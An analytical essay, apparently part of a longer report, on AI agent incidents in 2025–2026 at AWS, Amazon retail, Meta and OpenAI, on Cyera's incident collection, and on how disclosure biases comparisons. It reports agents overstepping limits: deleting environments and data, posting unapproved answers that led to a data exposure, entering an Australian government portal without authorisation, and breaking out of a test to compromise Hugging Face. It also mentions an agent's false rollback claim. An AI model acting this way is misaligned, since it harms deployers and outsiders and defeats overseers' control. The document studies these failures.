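In December 2025, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had an interruption to Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending. The Financial Times linked it to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages*, the interruption lasted 13 hours and began after Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

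Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on) and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It said the interruption was brief and affected only one of its 39 regions, and that it had received no customer inquiries about it. It also denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS. GeekWire called this rebuttal unusually pointed.

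The dispute over Kiro matters less than it may seem, because even on Amazon's account, somebody or something had more access than it should have had. Replit had the same problem five months earlier, so Amazon's emphasis on access controls strengthens the case that the outage repeated an early failure. But the rule of least privilege is much older than the Replit failure, and Amazon sells tools that other companies use to enforce it. The outage is good evidence that an expert company can fail to apply a rule it knows well, but it does little to show that Amazon had dismissed a startup's accident.

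Amazon then made peer review mandatory for production access, although it regarded the outage as minor. Many organisations would have ignored such a small incident. But three months later, an unapproved change to production contributed to a much larger outage at Amazon's retail business, so it is unclear how widely the new rule applied.

That outage was one of several in early March 2026. On March 2, shoppers saw wrong delivery times and some could not complete their purchases. The Indian Express, relaying press reports of an internal review, reports 120,000 lost orders and about 1.6 million website errors, and lists the AI coding assistant Q among the main contributors. On March 5, US orders fell by 99% and Amazon lost 6.3 million orders. The unapproved change was a key factor that day, and the newspaper does not mention an AI tool in connection with that outage. The Indian Express reports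 that the March 2 outage lasted six hours, while *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) gives that length for the March 5 outage.

Amazon and the press also disagree about the role of AI. Roytburg writes that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for a March 10 meeting, and that the first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents. Somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. In its public reply, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless called the cause "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let an engineer's error spread too far.

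Both explanations can be correct. Without the bad advice the engineer might not have made the error, and with better limits the error would have done less damage. Amazon may have deleted the reference because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing, so the deletion doesn't settle the matter. Corey Quinn, a longtime AWS commentator, was unimpressed by the company's two rebuttals, which he dates to around February 20 and March 11. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026), he describes Amazon's communications as having changed from "informing" to "coping".

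Only the 120,000 orders Amazon lost on March 2 have a reported link to AI. Also blaming AI for the 6.3 million lost on March 5 would overstate its part more than fiftyfold. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, attributes multiple outages in the store and at AWS to AI-assisted code and inadequate review, and presents this as undisputed. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, from the business school's accountable AI lab, includes Amazon's denial.

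Amazon was reacting to its own outages, and even its response is in dispute. Tom's Hardware's *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues* repeats the Financial Times' claim that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. The Indian Express describes a broader rule that two people must review an engineer's work before any code change, along with an audit of 335 critical systems. That rule would be compatible with Amazon's denial, because it wouldn't single out AI. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reports a 90-day limit on the effort.

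### Meta's data exposure

In March 2026, a Meta employee asked a technical question on an internal forum. A colleague had an AI agent analyse the question, and the agent posted a wrong answer without the colleague's permission. According to Techzine's *AI agent error leads to data breach at Meta*, the employee who had asked followed the answer, which exposed large amounts of company and user data to employees who weren't supposed to see it.

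The exposure lasted about two hours, and Meta classified it as Sev 1, its second-highest severity level. A spokesperson said that no user data was misused and that there was no evidence that anyone exploited the access, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. Outsiders can't check this, but if it's true, the incident was close to a near miss. Unlike Amazon, Meta does not seem to dispute that an agent was involved.

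This accident partly repeated one from the month before, when an agent used by Summer Yue, who works at Meta, deleted her emails. This time, the agent should have shown its draft to the engineer who had asked for the analysis, but again, apparently nothing outside the model forced it to. A simple approval button would have stopped it from posting, though NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data* called the agent "rogue". The button might also have prevented the exposure, if the engineer had noticed the mistake in the draft.

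The rest was less familiar. In ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, pointed out that the agent didn't need privileged access and "just needed a human to trust its output". He thinks most organisations are planning for a different kind of threat. The exposure could still have happened if the agent had been given the narrowest possible credentials, because an employee made the harmful change with their own permissions.

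The Replit agent's false claim about rollback was an early sign of this problem. But most of the advice people drew from the early incidents was about what agents can access. Few people concluded that employees should check an agent's answer before acting on it, even though an engineer at Amazon and an employee at Meta both failed to do so in the same month. The problem may be more common at large companies, where old wikis accumulate and people routinely follow instructions from colleagues they have never met.

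### OpenAI's agents on other organisations' systems

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal run by the Australian government. It reached some non-public files but apparently no personal medical information, according to Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later confirmed at the United Nations that the agent had gained access. *The Tireless Threat*, from the newsletter AI Central, reports that OpenAI did not notify the Australian authorities until September 10.

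In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test and compromised the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents ran on the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI used only internally, according to Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

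These cases are weak evidence of how often a typical company's agents will do such things. Most companies buy a finished model with its safeguards on, whereas OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards for the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. Developers also run enough agents to see very rare failures. If one run in a million ended in a break-in, to use an invented figure, a developer with two million runs a year would expect two break-ins annually, while a retailer with a thousand runs a year would expect one every thousand years.

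The Medicare case is closer to ordinary use, because a drug company might well ask an agent to research public spending on medicines. But it is unclear whether OpenAI's agent had the safeguards that a customer's agent would have.

Both cases suggest that expertise alone does not prevent failure. OpenAI built these agents and employs people who study how they misbehave, and it was running a test when they attacked Hugging Face. Inexperience, which a firm might blame for Lemkin's accident, does not explain this attack. Google disclosed on September 18 that its Gemini model had also got into three companies' systems during a security test in May, according to AI Central. Moon (2026) reports in *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* that a Meta model hacked an outside organisation during testing and that Meta blamed its evaluation partner.

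Google's accident came two months before the Hugging Face intrusion and involved the same general danger, a test that could affect real systems. A warning could have helped OpenAI, but Google didn't disclose the accident until two months after the intrusion, so OpenAI couldn't have learned from it in time unless Google had shared it privately.

In the accidents at Replit and PocketOS, the people who chose to use the agent lost the data, although PocketOS's customers suffered too. The Australian government and Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its agents. A company has less incentive to be careful when the harm falls on outsiders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent causes $10,000 of expected harm a year, of which $8,000 falls on outsiders, and a $5,000 safeguard would prevent all of it. The safeguard would prevent more harm than it costs, but a company that counts only its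 own $2,000 loss won't buy it unless a court, a regulator or a worried customer makes it count the rest.

Outsiders may not find out about these failures. AI Central also reports that OpenAI's agents posted 53 user-uploaded images to public hosting sites, and that OpenAI can't identify the users because it can no longer match the images to their accounts.

### Repeated and new causes

The table shows whether each of the five conditions from the early incidents was present in the new incidents. As before, "present" means the dangerous condition existed. The retail column covers only the incident in which Amazon says an engineer followed an AI tool's advice.

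| Condition | AWS, December 2025 | Amazon retail, March 2026 | Meta, March 2026 | Medicare portal, June 2026 | Hugging Face, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive permissions | Present | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| No confirmation before destructive actions | Probably present | Absent | Absent | Unknown | Present |
| Test and production not separated | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Present |
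| Backups within reach | Unknown | Unknown | Does not apply | Does not apply | Unknown |
| Action beyond the task | Disputed | Absent | Present | Present | Present |

Some of these entries are judgements. Amazon made peer review mandatory after the AWS outage, which suggests that nobody had to approve the change beforehand. Missing confirmation isn't listed as a problem at Amazon's retail business or at Meta because a person made the harmful change, although Meta's agent did post its answer without approval. Backups don't apply to the Meta and Medicare cases because a backup can't undo a data exposure.

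The clearest repeats of early failures are the excessive permissions at AWS and the failed isolation at OpenAI. OpenAI's agents got out of a supposedly isolated test and into live systems three months after PocketOS's agent had done much the same. The technical details differ, but a developer that had taken the PocketOS failure seriously would have had reason to check whether its own tests were isolated.

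The failure that recurs most often is an agent acting beyond its task. This is weak evidence that a company failed to learn from earlier cases, because even a careful company can't rule it out. But if the company has taken precautions, the agent should be able to do only limited damage.

Three features of these failures are new or nearly new. First, a person carried out the harmful step at Meta and at Amazon's retail business, so the human approval that might have saved Yue's emails was in effect already there. Second, hundreds of agents acted together against Hugging Face. A startup with a single coding agent could not have experienced this, although researchers had warned about failures that appear only at scale. Third, OpenAI's agents harmed organisations that had not deployed them. A company cannot prevent this just by limiting what each of its tokens permits if its agents can obtain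 access that somebody else controls. It would also have to restrict which outside systems they can contact.

None of the three views fits this mixture neatly. The AWS outage is consistent with large firms ignoring early failures, but also with firms trying to learn from them and overlooking one role among thousands. The newer causes fit the view that early caution can't prevent later harm. But five cases can't show how many outages narrower permissions prevented elsewhere.

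Nearly half of the table's entries are unknown, compared with two of the fifteen for Replit, PocketOS and Yue's inbox. Lemkin, Crane and Yue publicly described their accidents in some detail, while much of what outsiders know about Amazon and Meta comes from leaked documents and short statements by spokespeople.

### Cyera's collection of 188 cases

A larger collection of incidents might give a better comparison of small and large organisations. The security company Cyera published one in May 2026, *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026). It describes 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, taken from the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, safety research, the security press and online discussions of software failures. Halamish and Tokarev used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the data, pick out damage by agents and group the cases, and their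 team reviewed the results by hand.

This left 344 cases relevant to businesses. According to the summary, autonomous AI systems directly harmed an organisation in 188 of them, without any outside attacker. Elsewhere, Halamish and Tokarev describe the 188 as cases that involved companies' production environments, which is a different criterion. Their three categories contain 59 cases of poor access control or bypassed guardrails, 22 of exposed data and 137 of real-world damage. These add up to 218, which matches neither 344 nor 188. Some cases may belong to two categories, but Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference.

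The individual entries also need checking. The PocketOS entry lists some data as permanently lost, although Crane had announced a month earlier that it had been recovered. The AWS entry attributes the outage to an agent's autonomous decision and omits Amazon's denial. The damage category includes robotaxis that froze and stranded passengers, a failure that has little to do with an office agent's permissions. The collection is therefore more useful as a list of things that can go wrong than as a source of precise counts.

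Deletion of data or code is the most common type of damage, with 65 cases, and Halamish and Tokarev attribute these overwhelmingly to coding agents that ran without a confirmation step. The Replit accident had already shown this danger in July 2025, which suggests that firms repeated a known mistake. According to RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a Russian news report, Cyera estimates that mandatory human confirmation of irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 cases. Halamish and Tokarev don't give that estimate. It is plausible for deletions, but confirmation would have been less useful in cases like Meta's, where a person made the harmful change.

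We can't tell from the collection whether large organisations repeat this mistake as often as small ones, because Halamish and Tokarev don't report the size of the deployers. Many of their examples come from individual users of Claude Code who reported problems on GitHub. One of them left the agent alone for about 40 minutes and found that it had deleted much of his computer's main drive. The loss was serious for him, but it isn't evidence about a company with central backups and a security team.

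Similar failures at small and large deployers allow a rough comparison. Halamish and Tokarev found three cases in which agents stuck in loops ran up bills of $47,000. *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon accidentally spent $1.8 million on Claude for a coding project and that nobody noticed for nearly five months. The cause at Amazon may not have been a loop, but a spending limit would have helped in all of these cases. Amazon's bill was 38 times as large but tiny next to its planned $200 billion of capital spending for the year, which may be why it went unnoticed for so long, whereas a startup would probably notice a missing $47,000 within a month.

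Deletions don't show the same pattern. Engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when it destroyed the live site, including a database with years of course data. Nolan (2026) reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS, and argues that small teams can absorb mistakes while one bad deployment at a company like Amazon can affect millions of customers. The March 2 outage fits this argument, but large companies also have more ways to contain damage. Amazon says no customer asked about the AWS outage in December, whereas Grigorev nearly lost years of work.

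### Unequal disclosure

Even if the deployers' sizes were known, a comparison based on public cases would be misleading, because small and large organisations disclose different things. A hobbyist can file a complaint on GitHub in five minutes, and a founder may want publicity, as Crane did. An engineer at a large company usually needs permission to speak, and the company's lawyers have strong reasons to refuse.

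Differences in disclosure can reverse the comparison between small and large firms. Suppose agents cause 50 incidents at small firms and 200 at the same number of large firms, and the public hears about 40% of the incidents at small firms and 2% of those at large ones. The public record then contains 20 incidents at small firms and 4 at large ones. Small firms would seem to have five times as many incidents, although large firms actually had four times as many. These numbers are invented, but a large gap in disclosure is likely. In one survey, 65% of organisations reported at least one incident involving agents within a year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms*, while Halamish and Tokarev found only 344 public cases in almost three years.

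The bias also depends on the type of failure. Amazon can't hide an outage that stops people from shopping, and reporters will investigate it more thoroughly than they would a startup's outage. Data exposed inside a company is much easier to keep quiet, and the public might never have heard of Meta's incident if The Information hadn't reported it. Halamish and Tokarev expect exposed secrets and poor access controls to be heavily underreported, partly because companies sometimes don't notice them. A public collection will therefore make large firms look more prone to outages, and less prone to leaks, than they are.

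The growth in reported cases has a similar problem. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, then a sharp increase from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. More agents would produce more accidents even if each deployment became safer. People may also have become more willing to report accidents once the press took an interest.

A fair comparison would need a record that doesn't depend on firms' willingness to disclose their failures. Railway, for example, could compare the share of agent deletions through its API that small and large customers later undo. Railway would have to separate agents from ordinary scripts, and the data would cover only one kind of failure, but they would include failures that customers never made public.
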